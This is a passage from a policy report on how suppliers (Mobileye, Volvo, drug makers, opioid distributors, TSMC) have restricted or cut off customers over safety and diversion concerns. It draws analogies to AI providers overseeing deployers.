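Tesla tightened Autopilot in September 2016. Above 45 mph, the new software gave its first warning after three minutes if the car was following another and after two if it wasn't. A driver who got three warnings lost automatic steering for an hour or until the next restart. Musk said the update would probably have prevented Brown's death. Tesla announced it on September 11, three days before Shashua's interview, when the company was already facing a federal investigation, bad publicity and a call from Consumer Reports to require hands on the wheel. Mobileye's departure may have added to the pressure, but there is no sign that it was decisive.

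The changes were also modest. A United Nations rule for lane-keeping systems, adopted around the same time, required a visual warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and a controlled shutdown after a minute. The NTSB noted in 2017 that drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings. It concluded that force on the wheel was a poor measure of attention, because a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. It recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers restrict their systems to the roads they were designed for and find better ways to detect inattention.

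Federal agencies disagreed about how much blame Tesla deserved. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with Brown's overreliance on Autopilot, whose design let him disengage from driving for long periods. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) also investigated Autopilot after the crash and closed its investigation without finding a defect in the crash-avoidance systems. None of the companies it contacted had designed the emergency braking in their cars, up to the 2016 model year, to respond to crossing vehicles. A stricter supplier could not have sold Tesla a chip that detected the truck, but it could have insisted on settings that kept Brown's attention on the road.

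Tesla argued that Autopilot was safer than ordinary driving, citing one known death in 130 million miles compared with one in every 60 million miles worldwide. But one death is far too few to establish a rate, and drivers used Autopilot mostly on highways, which have fewer deaths per mile than other roads.

In October 2016 Tesla began building cars with its own vision software, which ran on a computer from the chipmaker Nvidia. The first of these cars temporarily lacked automatic emergency braking, which the cars with Mobileye's chip already had. In the expected-harm calculation, the chance of substitution was close to one, and the substitute was worse at first. Mobileye also gave up whatever influence it had over the next version of Autopilot.

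Mobileye probably had more influence in the fall of 2015, when Tesla was about to launch and had no replacement ready. By July 2016, Tesla was already preparing to do without Mobileye. In 2015, Mobileye could have tried to suspend chip supply until Tesla agreed to hands-on activation, and Tesla would have lost sales while it refused. Whether the contract allowed this isn't public. If it didn't, Mobileye could have asked for that right before agreeing to supply the chip.

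The problem the NTSB had described continued after Mobileye and Tesla ended their partnership. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million US cars because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. The remedy was another software update with more warnings.

In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash in Key Largo, Florida, and the driver, George McGee, 67% responsible, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). McGee had dropped his phone while driving a 2019 Model S in April 2019 and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. The damages came to about $243 million, of which $200 million was punitive. The judge upheld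 the verdict in February 2026 because the trial evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

An appeals court may still overturn the verdict or reduce the damages. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in July 2026 Florida's attorney general, joined by Alabama's and Georgia's, asked a federal appeals court to throw out the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber, a business lobby, objects that the verdict would oblige carmakers to adopt features that are not industry standard.

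McGee's car was built after Tesla had switched to its own vision system, so Mobileye had no part in that crash. Leaving protected Mobileye's reputation, which was one of Shashua's stated aims, but there is much less evidence that it helped drivers or pedestrians.

### Volvo's brakes in Uber's test cars

Uber tested its self-driving software in modified Volvo XC90 SUVs. Each came from the factory with City Safety, a system that could detect pedestrians and cyclists, warn the driver of an imminent collision, and brake if the driver didn't respond. Uber's cars turned it off automatically whenever Uber's software was driving.

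On the evening of March 18, 2018, one of these cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that Uber's software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognized her as a pedestrian. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and with each change it discarded her previous locations, so it couldn't predict that she was walking into the car's path.

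The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the collision. Uber had programmed it to then wait one second before braking, because the company worried about false alarms and expected the person in the driver's seat to take over. The software did not alert her when the delay began. She had been looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before the collision. The car was traveling at 39 mph when she began to steer, just before it hit Herzberg.

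Volvo simulated how City Safety would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The SUV avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. City Safety would have started braking 1.4 seconds before the original impact, and slowing the car would have given her time to walk clear.

Volvo had an interest in this result, and it assumed in its model that the sensors worked perfectly. When the car would have needed to brake, it was also going slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed for which Volvo had designed the system's pedestrian function. But the result has independent support. Thatcham Research, a British organization, drove a standard 2017 XC90 at a dummy pushing a bicycle, at the speed of the Tempe car, and the SUV either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly. David Zuby of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety told Claims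 Journal (2018) that the system would have prevented or mitigated the crash. The NTSB concluded only that the system might have done so.

The NTSB found that the operator's distraction was the probable cause of the crash, and that Uber's poor oversight of operators and weak assessment of risk contributed. It also found that Uber increased the danger by switching off Volvo's system without replacing all of its functions. Uber's software did not brake as hard as Volvo's system could, and it would brake hard only to prevent a collision, not to make an unavoidable one less deadly.

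### What Volvo knew and what it did next

Volvo already knew that Uber had disabled its safeguard, because it had enabled Uber to build the cars that way. The NTSB's final report gives a reason on which Volvo and Uber agreed. The radars in Volvo's and Uber's systems used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and Volvo had not designed the brakes to choose between conflicting commands from two systems. This is a better reason than the one in early reports, which sounds reckless. Fortune (2018), reporting the NTSB's preliminary findings, wrote that Uber turned off the braking to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior".

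There was a reasonable case for switching City Safety off, but only if something equally good replaced it. Volvo could have asked Uber what would stop the car in an emergency. A full answer would have included the one-second delay, the reliance on a person to notice the danger, and Uber's reduction in the fall of 2017 from two operators per car to one. Uber also rarely checked the video that would have shown operators using their phones. Volvo may not have known any of this, but it knew enough to ask. An AI provider is in a similar position when a deployer turns off the provider's content filter and promises to use another.

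Within days of the crash, Aptiv, which made the radar and camera for Volvo's system, told Bloomberg that Uber had disabled the system and that the technology had not failed. Mobileye, whose chips Aptiv used, ran its own software on the crash video released by police and reported that the software detected Herzberg about a second before impact. Both suppliers defended their products, but their statements came too late to warn the people who needed to know about Uber's cars.

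Volvo kept working with Uber and helped fix the problems. Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there a week later. When Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December, Volvo's City Safety system stayed on while Uber's software drove. Uber had moved its own radars to a different frequency, and the two companies had worked out which system should control the brakes when both issued emergency commands. Uber also removed the one-second delay, put a second person back in each car, and limited testing to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. The NTSB judged that keeping Volvo's system on reduced the risk.

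Volvo could not take sole credit, since Uber was also under pressure to change after a death, a federal investigation and a state suspension. But Uber needed Volvo's engineers to make the two systems work together, and Volvo could not have helped if it had cut Uber off. The repair took nine months. Volvo could have insisted on it before letting Uber turn the braking off, when it would only have delayed Uber's tests.

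## Drug makers, executions and opioid orders

Mobileye and Volvo dealt directly with the companies whose safety choices were in question. Drug makers mostly sell to wholesalers, which resell to hospitals, pharmacies and prisons, so a maker that wants to cut off one kind of user has to control everyone in between. Several makers did this voluntarily to keep their drugs out of executions. US law requires suppliers to withhold opioids and some other dangerous drugs from certain customers.

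### How Lundbeck kept pentobarbital from prisons

Until 2010, most US states began a lethal injection with sodium thiopental, an anesthetic whose only US maker was Hospira. Hospira objected to this use. It had stopped production because it lacked an ingredient, and it planned to restart at a plant in Italy, where the authorities wanted assurance that none of the drug would be used in executions. Hospira decided it couldn't promise that, and in January 2011 it abandoned thiopental. Hospitals lost the drug too, which dismayed American anesthesiologists.

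Prisons turned to pentobarbital, a sedative that the Danish company Lundbeck sold as Nembutal for severe epilepsy. Lundbeck first wrote to prisons in 11 states demanding that they stop, and none replied, according to the Death Penalty Information Center, a US research group that tracks executions. A Lundbeck spokesman said the company was in an "ethical dilemma" because it opposed the drug's use in executions but wanted patients to keep their medicine.

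Lundbeck changed how it distributed Nembutal in the summer of 2011, after months of protests by human rights campaigners. *Lundbeck moves to stop use of Nembutal for executions in USA* (PharmaTimes, 2011) reports that the company stopped supplying the drug through ordinary wholesalers and used only a "drop-ship" program, in which a specialty pharmacy sent each order straight to the buyer. Hospitals could still buy the drug, but all buyers first had to sign a form promising not to redistribute it. Lundbeck refused orders from prisons in states that were carrying out lethal injections, according to its announcement, reproduced in *Lundbeck overhauls pentobarbital distribution program to restrict misuse* (Nessuno tocchi Caino, 2011).

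Drug makers already shipped about 9% of their products, typically costly cancer treatments, through the kind of system Lundbeck used, according to Pharmaceutical Processing World. A consultant quoted there said the system also protected Lundbeck by letting it prove that it had done everything it could. Lundbeck's chief executive, Ulf Wiinberg, said the company couldn't "make guarantees" because it had never sold directly to prisons, the Death Penalty Information Center reports. When Lundbeck sold Nembutal to Akorn at the end of 2011, Akorn agreed to keep the restrictions.

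Pfizer bought Hospira in 2015 and followed Lundbeck's example the next year by restricting seven drugs that states used or might use in executions, including the sedative midazolam and the paralytic vecuronium. Wholesalers could buy the drugs only if they agreed not to resell them to prisons for lethal injections, and government buyers had to certify that the drugs were for patients. More than 20 other companies had already adopted similar limits.

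Lundbeck's approach was better for patients than Hospira's. Both companies wanted to stop their drugs from being used in executions, but Hospira withdrew its drug from everyone, whereas Lundbeck cut off prisons and kept supplying hospitals. An AI provider worried about one kind of deployment has the same choice, and can usually cut off only those customers more easily than a drug maker can, because it controls access account by account.

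### What the prisons used instead

Some states had sought thiopental abroad even before Hospira left the market. An index of correspondence released by the FDA, the US medicines regulator, lists a November 2010 letter from the head of Arizona's prisons about the release of a thiopental shipment. Britain and then the European Union responded with export controls, and a US court ordered the FDA to stop letting unapproved thiopental into the country.

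Lundbeck's restrictions did not affect the pentobarbital that prisons already had, and Texas kept using its stock until 2013. Other states replaced pentobarbital with midazolam, which sedates people but isn't a general anesthetic. Some of those executions went badly. In 2014 Arizona gave Joseph Wood 15 doses each of midazolam and an opioid, and he took nearly two hours to die.

States also got around the manufacturers by using compounding pharmacies, which mix medicines from raw ingredients, normally for patients who need something the big companies don't sell. South Dakota used compounded pentobarbital in 2012, and Texas did the next year. A compounding pharmacy has no contract with Lundbeck or Pfizer, so neither company had contractual grounds to object. The pharmacy's position is somewhat like that of a deployer running an open-weight model, except that someone still has to make the drug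 and can come under pressure. When the name of the pharmacy supplying Texas became public in 2013, its owner complained of hate mail and press inquiries and asked for the drug back, but Texas refused.

States responded by keeping their drug suppliers' names secret. Georgia classified them as a state secret in 2013. South Carolina, which had executed nobody since 2011, passed a secrecy law in 2023, obtained pentobarbital within months and resumed executions in September 2024. The Death Penalty Information Center (2026) documented further efforts to conceal details of executions in the first half of 2026, including new laws intended to avoid judicial review. Secrecy protects willing suppliers from protesters, but it also prevents a manufacturer that doesn't want its drug used in executions from finding out that a prison has it.

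Finally, some states turned to methods that don't need drugs. Alabama carried out the first nitrogen execution in January 2024, making a man breathe the gas through a mask until he died from lack of oxygen. In 2025 Louisiana used nitrogen to end a 15-year pause in executions, and South Carolina executed Brad Sigmon by firing squad, according to Death Penalty Focus' *14 people have been executed in eight states so far this year*. Three large gas companies have refused to supply nitrogen for executions, but nitrogen makes up most of the air and has many industrial uses, so a boycott is harder to enforce than one on an epilepsy drug.

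Nitrogen may also be crueler. Anthony Boyd, a prisoner in Alabama, asked to die by firing squad instead, arguing that nitrogen would suffocate him slowly. The Supreme Court turned him down. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that it had denied him "the barest form of mercy" (quoted in Davis Vanguard's *Surge in Death Penalty Cases Results in 47 Executions Across 11 States*, 2026). If prisoners suffer more from midazolam or nitrogen than from the original drugs, the manufacturers' refusal made some executions worse.

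### Execution numbers before and after

The Death Penalty Information Center (2026) publishes a count for every year since 1976. The figure for 2026 comes from Axios' *America is seeing an uptick in executions* (2026).

| Year | US executions | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 98 | The modern peak |
| 2010 | 46 | Last full year before Hospira and Lundbeck acted |
| 2012 | 43 | Prisons still had stocks of pentobarbital |
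| 2016 | 20 | Pfizer restricted its drugs |
| 2019 | 22 | Last year before the pandemic |
| 2021 | 11 | The recent low |
| 2024 | 25 | First executions by nitrogen |
| 2025 | 47 | 19 of them in Florida |
| 2026, to early September | 24 | 14 of them in Florida |

Executions fell by three-quarters between 2010 and 2021, but the drug companies probably didn't cause all of that drop. The number had already halved between 1999 and 2010, when prisons could still get the drugs, falling by an average of about 7% a year. It fell by about 8% a year from 2010 to 2019, so the decline barely sped up. The pandemic then held the numbers down in 2020 and 2021. Courts were also sending far fewer people to death row, with 23 new death sentences in 2025 compared with a peak of 325 in 1986.

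The rise in executions in 2025 also does not prove that the restrictions had stopped working. Michigan Public's *Executions nearly double in 2025 due to dramatic rise in Florida* (2025) reports that most of the increase came from Florida, which had been able to carry out lethal injections throughout the previous decade. Robin Maher, director of the Death Penalty Information Center, told Axios that the increase reflected the Trump administration's enthusiasm for the death penalty and some state officials' willingness to go along with it. Still, the country executed one more person in 2025 than in 2010, so the restrictions cannot stop a government determined to proceed.

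Individual states provide better evidence of an effect. Death Penalty Focus attributes the long pauses in Louisiana and South Carolina to their inability to get drugs. According to its *The US is on track to execute more people this year*, Ohio's governor halted executions until lawmakers adopt another method. He had said he feared that manufacturers would stop selling the state medicines for its patients if it used their products to kill people, so the companies' leverage came from the other products they sold Ohio. A pause of ten or fifteen years matters to the people on death row, some of whom may win an appeal or die of natural causes in that time. But the national totals can't show how many executions the companies prevented rather than delayed.

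### The lawsuits in Nevada and Nebraska

Manufacturers went to court when states got around their restrictions. In July 2018 Nevada was hours from executing Scott Dozier when a state judge blocked it from using midazolam made by Alvogen. The company said Nevada had used subterfuge to buy the drug through a wholesaler, knowing that Alvogen didn't allow its use in executions. Two other manufacturers joined the case. That September the judge decided Alvogen would probably win and kept the ban in place. Dozier killed himself in January 2019. Nevada later settled with the companies and agreed to return the drugs.

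Nebraska won a similar case a month after Dozier's planned execution. The German company Fresenius Kabi told a federal court that it believed the state had improperly obtained two of its drugs for the execution of Carey Dean Moore. The judge refused to intervene. He thought the damage to the company's reputation was speculative, since Nebraska had not named the manufacturer, and he gave weight to the state's interest in carrying out the sentence. An appeals court agreed, and Nebraska executed Moore on August 14, 2018.

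A manufacturer's contract binds the wholesaler that signed it, but a court may or may not hold later buyers to it. Nebraska's secrecy helped the state in court, because the manufacturer had trouble showing that anyone would connect its name with the execution. AI developers whose models reach deployers through cloud companies should expect similar difficulty enforcing their restrictions against deployers if those restrictions appear only in the contract with the reseller.

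### The duty to withhold suspicious opioid orders

Unlike Lundbeck, opioid distributors can't choose whether to act. Companies that supply pharmacies with opioids such as oxycodone must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and guard against "diversion", which means legally made drugs reaching illegal buyers. Judge Cornelia Pillard explained these duties for a federal appeals court in *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (Pillard, 2017).

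A distributor must run a system that identifies suspicious orders, including those unusually large, unusually frequent or very different from the customer's normal pattern. It must report these orders to the DEA, then either refuse or investigate them. It may ship a suspicious order only if the investigation shows that the drugs are unlikely to be diverted.

A drug supplier must hold a suspicious order until it has resolved its doubts, whereas an AI provider usually keeps serving a deployer while it looks into a concern. The supplier can still fill the customer's other orders, so this duty is much narrower than a duty to cut the customer off.

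After paying $500,000 in 2009 to settle earlier DEA charges, Masters Pharmaceutical set up a system for screening orders that was reasonable on paper. For each controlled drug, a computer program set a pharmacy's limit at its highest monthly total of doses ordered in the past six months. The program held any order that took the pharmacy over that limit in a 30-day period. Staff then had to call the pharmacy for an explanation, check it independently, and get a list of everything the pharmacy had dispensed in the latest month. They also had to review the pharmacy's file, including notes from any visits to the premises, for warning signs such as a crowd from out of state in the parking lot.

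The staff often skipped these steps. They deleted some held orders and reduced others until they no longer triggered the program, then shipped them without telling the DEA. When they did call, they tended to accept whatever they were told. One pharmacy said it needed so much oxycodone because it served two small nursing homes, and nobody recorded the homes' names or asked how many people lived there. Another said it was in a building with 60 doctors, and nobody asked what kind of medicine they practiced. Employees sometimes noted that they were filling an order "with reservation" but didn't report it.

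Masters could have found many warning signs. Englewood Specialty Pharmacy told Masters that controlled drugs made up 30% of its prescriptions, but the pharmacy's own records showed nearly 70%. At another pharmacy, customers paid cash for 85% of their controlled drugs. A third bought oxycodone from Masters for $39 when insurers reimbursed only $32, so it was hard to see how the pharmacy could profit from legitimate sales.

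The main legal dispute was how much evidence makes an order suspicious. An administrative judge had largely sided with Masters, reasoning that it had to report an order only if its staff found that diversion was likely. The DEA's acting head disagreed, ruling that even slight or inconclusive evidence can justify suspicion, and revoked the company's registration. The appeals court upheld the revocation in June 2017 because Masters had failed to report suspicious orders, so it didn't have to rule on whether the company had also broken the duty to withhold them.

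A low threshold makes sense for the first step, as it did for suspending the homework app, because reporting an order or holding it for a day or two usually does less damage than closing an account if the suspicion is wrong. The court also explained that shrinking an order wasn't enough because, although it may have kept some oxycodone off the street, it hid from the DEA that a pharmacy was trying to buy unusual amounts. An AI provider that lowers a deployer's rate limit without telling anyone why could hide a warning in the same way.

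### Pharmacies with several distributors

Even a diligent distributor couldn't see what a pharmacy bought from other distributors. If a pharmacy bought 5,000 oxycodone tablets a month from each of four distributors, each would see a steady customer with modest orders, and none would see the 20,000-tablet total. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Drug Control* (2020) that pharmacies often have innocent reasons for using several suppliers, such as protection against shortages. So a distributor couldn't treat the practice itself as proof of wrongdoing. The head of McKesson, one of the largest distributors, told Congress in 2018 that only the DEA could see "the entire landscape".

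The DEA already had the missing figures, because distributors report their opioid sales to it. In February 2018 it gave them a lookup tool, and a law passed that October required it to share more. By February 2019 a distributor could enter a pharmacy's registration number and see how many suppliers had sold to it in the last six months of available data and how much each had sold, but not the suppliers' names. The DEA (2019) suggested that many suppliers selling unusual quantities to the same pharmacy might be a "red flag" and a reason to talk to the pharmacy.

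GAO found that a distributor with thousands of customers had to look them up in the tool one at a time, using a single login for the whole company. The tool counted each of a distributor's warehouses as a separate supplier, so an ordinary pharmacy could appear to be shopping around. It also combined different strengths of the same drug, although drug abusers prefer some strengths to others. The DEA was reluctant to release more detail because distributors could use it to study their competitors' business.

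The DEA had received at least 1.5 million suspicious-order reports electronically since 2014, but its officials rarely used them to open investigations. Many reports gave no reason for the suspicion, and each distributor decided in its own way what was suspicious. Only two of the eight DEA field offices that GAO interviewed said that such a report had been the main reason for a criminal investigation in the past year.

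### The 2022 settlement

McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen agreed to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years to settle claims that they had helped fuel the opioid crisis, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Opioid Litigation* (2025). They also accepted detailed rules about their customers, set out in the part of the agreement called *Injunctive Relief* (2022). Most of these rules last ten years.

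Each distributor must set a limit, called a threshold, on how much of each controlled drug a pharmacy may buy. If an order exceeds the threshold, the distributor must block and report it, and may not ship it later. This is stricter than the rule in the Masters case, which let a distributor ship a reported order once it had dispelled its suspicion. A pharmacy can ask for a higher threshold, but the distributor must first examine the pharmacy's reasons and three months of its dispensing records. In a presentation, AmerisourceBergen (2022) warned pharmacies to expect more flagged orders, which it would cancel and report automatically.

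The agreement also says when a distributor should consider ending a pharmacy's supply of controlled drugs. Grounds include the pharmacy placing too many unexplained suspicious orders, making false statements on a questionnaire, refusing to provide data after a reasonable time, and continuing to fill suspicious prescriptions after a warning. A distributor that decides to keep a customer it has doubts about must write down why, and a documented decision made in good faith does not by itself count as a violation.

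Much of the agreement is about who makes these decisions. Sales staff can't set thresholds or overrule the compliance department, and distributors may not pay commissions based on targets for controlled drugs. If the compliance department cuts off a pharmacy, the salesperson's pay must not fall as a result. So the agreement not only leaves decisions to disinterested staff but also removes a reason for their colleagues to pressure them. AI companies could easily copy the rule on pay.

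Each distributor sees only its own sales to a pharmacy, so the agreement requires the three companies to fund an independent clearinghouse. It is supposed to combine their sales records, and eventually those of other distributors and pharmacies, and show each company a pharmacy's total orders without revealing which rival sold what. The companies may use the data only to prevent diversion. According to the official summary by National Opioid Settlement, each company must account for the others' shipments as well as its own. The companies committed $39 million to the clearinghouse over ten years, a small sum compared with the settlement.

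The clearinghouse also makes it harder for a pharmacy to switch quietly to another supplier. A distributor has five business days to report that it has cut off a pharmacy or refused to take one on. If that pharmacy then buys nothing but controlled drugs from another participating distributor, the second distributor must consider dropping it too, but doesn't have to, because the first may have been wrong. This arrangement comes closer than any one company could to meeting Kraakman's condition that gatekeepers act reliably. AI providers similarly can't see all of a deployer's requests when it spreads them across several models. Sharing totals rather than customer records might be one way to address this without helping competitors.

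The thresholds can also harm patients. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that they have made some pharmacies hesitant to order buprenorphine, a controlled drug that treats opioid addiction. Medical Xpress (2023) also describes unintended consequences of the new controls. Distributors aren't allowed to tell pharmacies what their thresholds are, presumably because a dishonest pharmacy would order just below the limit. As a result, an honest pharmacy can't tell how close it is to the limit and may turn away a new patient to be safe. The agreement tells distributors to consider access to addiction treatment when they add drugs to the list of those most often diverted, yet it classes buprenorphine sold without a second, protective ingredient as high-risk.

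It would be hard to estimate how many lives, if any, these controls saved. By the time of the settlement, illegally made fentanyl had become a leading cause of overdose deaths, and distributors could not block it because it was not ordered through them. Drug users who lost their supply from pharmacies may also have switched to more dangerous drugs.

### Drugs that only approved pharmacies may supply

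The law makes the manufacturers of some medicines responsible for how others handle them. The FDA can require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy, or REMS, when a drug's dangers would otherwise outweigh its benefits. A strict REMS might require doctors to take training, patients to have regular blood tests, or pharmacies to check each prescription before dispensing the drug. Pharmacy Times explains that manufacturers may sell only through pharmacies that agree to the conditions, and that distributors may have to ship only to enrolled sites. The manufacturer therefore has to stop supplying a pharmacy that loses its approval for not complying.

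The FDA reaches pharmacies through the manufacturer because, under these rules, it has power only over the manufacturer, as Drug Topics notes. If the manufacturer doesn't meet its obligations, the agency can keep the drug off the market. The FDA's template for these programs says that the company "must ensure" that doctors, pharmacies and others comply. The company therefore knows it has the right to police its customers. It also can't easily be lenient with a large pharmacy chain, because its own product is at stake.

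Critics say such programs can delay treatment, and the clozapine program shows how. Clozapine helps people with schizophrenia when other drugs have failed, but it can cause a dangerous fall in white blood cells, so pharmacies had to verify blood tests before dispensing it. In November 2021 the manufacturers switched to a new system, and many doctors and pharmacists couldn't enroll or get through on the phone. Patients who suddenly stop taking clozapine can relapse, so the FDA announced within days that it would temporarily not enforce some of the requirements. In 2025 the agency abolished the program after concluding that the drug's labeling was enough to manage the risk. A supplier can cause serious harm by withholding something essential over a missing form, even when the form serves a sensible safety condition.

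Manufacturers have also had a commercial reason to apply the restrictions too widely. Before the FDA approves a generic drug, the generic company normally has to show that its version works in the body like the original, which requires samples of the original. It can usually buy these from a wholesaler, but if the drug is restricted, it has to ask the original manufacturer, whose monopoly the generic would threaten.

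Mylan, a generic drug maker, sued Celgene in 2014 over access to samples of thalidomide and a related cancer drug, lenalidomide. Thalidomide causes severe birth defects, so Celgene controlled who received it through a safety program. Mylan said it had spent years trying to buy samples for testing and that Celgene used the program as a pretext for refusing. Celgene denied breaking the law, and the companies settled in 2019 before a trial could establish its motive. The case is harder to judge than the dispute between Tesla and Mobileye because Celgene's safety program was clearly justified for patients, even if its refusal to sell samples was not.

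Congress dealt with the problem in December 2019 by letting generic companies sue for samples that a manufacturer won't sell on reasonable terms. It also dropped the rule that a generic had to share a single safety system with the original drug unless the FDA granted a waiver, according to amendment notes published by Counsel Stack. Under that rule, the original manufacturer could delay a competitor by dragging out negotiations over the shared system. For drugs with strict safety programs, a generic company now asks the FDA to confirm that its testing plans protect people adequately. Once the FDA has done so, the manufacturer can't refuse to sell just because it says it finds the safeguards inadequate.

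## TSMC and the chips that reached Huawei

Taiwan's TSMC is the world's largest foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. In October 2024 it suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a chip matching one that Sophgo had ordered was found inside a Huawei AI processor. The United States restricts what Huawei can buy on national security grounds. The concern was diversion to a barred buyer, as with the opioid distributors, and nobody accused Sophgo of removing a safeguard. The case is relevant to unsafe deployment because it shows that a supplier can learn how a customer used its product, but may learn this only after the product has shipped.

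### What a foundry knows about its customers

A chip designer sends the foundry a file describing the chip's circuits. The foundry prints many copies of those circuits on a disc of silicon. The foundry or another company then cuts the disc into chips and packages them, sometimes joining several chips and memory into one processor. The designer may sell the packaged product to a company the foundry has never dealt with.

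So the foundry has a customer's name, a design file and a delivery address, but it doesn't see the end user. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, explained in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that the foundry may not even know how powerful the finished product will be. A contract can forbid the foundry to analyze the design file, because the file contains the customer's trade secrets. Even a foundry that is allowed to analyze the file can find it hard to judge the chip's performance from it. And if another company packages the chips, that company can build them into a product that exceeds the legal performance limit.

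In October 2023, BIS told foundries to be suspicious of any product that combined high-bandwidth memory, which AI processors need, with more than 50 billion transistors. It later found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the export-control limit. A customer could order a chip with just under 50 billion transistors and describe it as harmless, and the guidance didn't help the foundry check.

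An AI provider that can read a deployer's system prompt is better informed than this.

### The teardown

TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B processor and found a TSMC chip inside, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). TSMC alerted the US government in the first half of October 2024. Businessworld reports that it also notified Taiwan's authorities and began an investigation. TSMC had already stopped supplying its customer Sophgo when the press named that company later in the month.

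TSMC acted quickly, before the law required it to. Sophgo was not on a US restricted list, as Clarke notes in *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find*, so TSMC could not have caught the problem by checking the customer's name. Sophgo, an affiliate of the bitcoin-mining equipment maker Bitmain, said it had never had any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei. TechSpot, citing Reuters' unnamed sources, reports instead that Huawei passed its design to Sophgo once sanctions prevented Huawei from working with TSMC, and that Sophgo then passed the design to TSMC. If so, TSMC was making chips for Huawei, a former customer, under Sophgo's name.

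The suspension is easier to interpret than Mobileye's break with Tesla. TSMC gave up orders and drew attention to its own possible violation, and it doesn't sell AI processors that compete with Sophgo's. Fear of punishment is enough to explain why it acted.

TSMC had not found the problem through its own checks, which followed the chips from the customer only as far as the delivery address. TechInsights started with the finished product and traced it back to the supplier. TSMC could in principle have commissioned its own teardown of the 910B. An AI provider can do the equivalent for far less money by trying out a deployer's public app.

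### Chips already delivered and the possible fine

Analysts estimated that TSMC had produced nearly 3 million chips matching the design, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Could Face $1B+ Penalty in U.S. Probe* (2025). This estimate doesn't establish how many of them Huawei received. The suspension could not affect any chips that TSMC had already shipped.

In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC might have to pay a fine of $1 billion or more. The law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the unauthorized transactions, so a $1 billion fine would imply sales of at least $500 million. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*, the Commerce Department usually starts by sending a proposed charging letter that lists the violations and calculates the fine, and the company then has 30 days to respond. The department had taken no official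 action against TSMC by then, and no fine or settlement appears to have become public since.

The nearest precedent is Seagate's 2023 agreement to pay $300 million for shipping more than $1.1 billion worth of hard drives to Huawei. The fine was a little over a quarter of the sales value, far below the maximum allowed. Still, a supplier that faces such a fine has a much stronger reason to investigate its customers than an AI provider that risks only bad publicity.

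### From checking chips to checking customers

In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping China chips that could be used for AI and were made with 7-nanometer or more advanced processes (a smaller number means a newer generation of manufacturing). In January 2025, about three months after TSMC had acted on its own, the department added Sophgo to its Entity List, whose members can't receive US goods or technology without a license. The grounds for that group of listings included a risk of diversion to Huawei, according to the law firm Thompson Hine.

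BIS also changed what it expects of foundries. Under its January 2025 rule, a foundry has to presume that certain advanced chips need an export license, whatever the customer says about them. It can overcome the presumption in three ways:

- BIS has approved the designer. The first list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple and Tesla.
- An approved packaging company confirms roughly how many transistors the finished product contains.
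- The designer has its headquarters in Taiwan or another trusted country, has no parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo, and lets the foundry report on it to BIS.

For designers in the last group, the foundry must complete a questionnaire on matters such as whether the designer is a legitimate business, whether a freight company is listed as the final destination and whether anyone seems to be paying too much. The foundry must investigate any worrying answer before it goes ahead. Every quarter it also tells BIS which controlled chips it sold to these designers and how many, so the agency can see sales across foundries, as the DEA can across opioid distributors.

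BIS placed these duties on foundries because only a few can make such chips, while many companies design or package them. This choice fits Kraakman's condition that gatekeepers be able to detect misconduct at reasonable cost. With so few foundries, a designer that is cut off would also find it much harder to switch suppliers than the homework app would.

The rule let TSMC, which was on the list of approved packaging companies, examine certain Chinese designs and determine that they fell outside the controls. BIS closed that route on November 19, 2026. TSMC then told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometers and below unless the customer had a US license, according to two people cited in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Those customers can generally still order older 28- and 40-nanometer chips, provided the chips use no high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging.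 TSMC must also look more closely at customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packagers and shipping routes, including for orders placed through subsidiaries abroad.

Samsung also suspended some shipments, so Chinese designers can't simply move their orders there. They can still use China's own foundries, but these are less advanced.

The new approach will catch harmless products. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*, writes that the approach threatens chips for smartphones, televisions and cars, because designers now have to prove that their products don't break the rules. In terms of the earlier calculation, the US government has set a low threshold for acting and accepted many mistaken refusals. That is easier to defend for goods the supplier can't recall than for a service it can stop later.

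### Delivered chips and revocable access

A chip keeps working after its maker cuts off the buyer. TSMC could refuse Sophgo's next order, but it had no way to disable the chips in Huawei's processors. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that diverted computing power is hard to track or reclaim.

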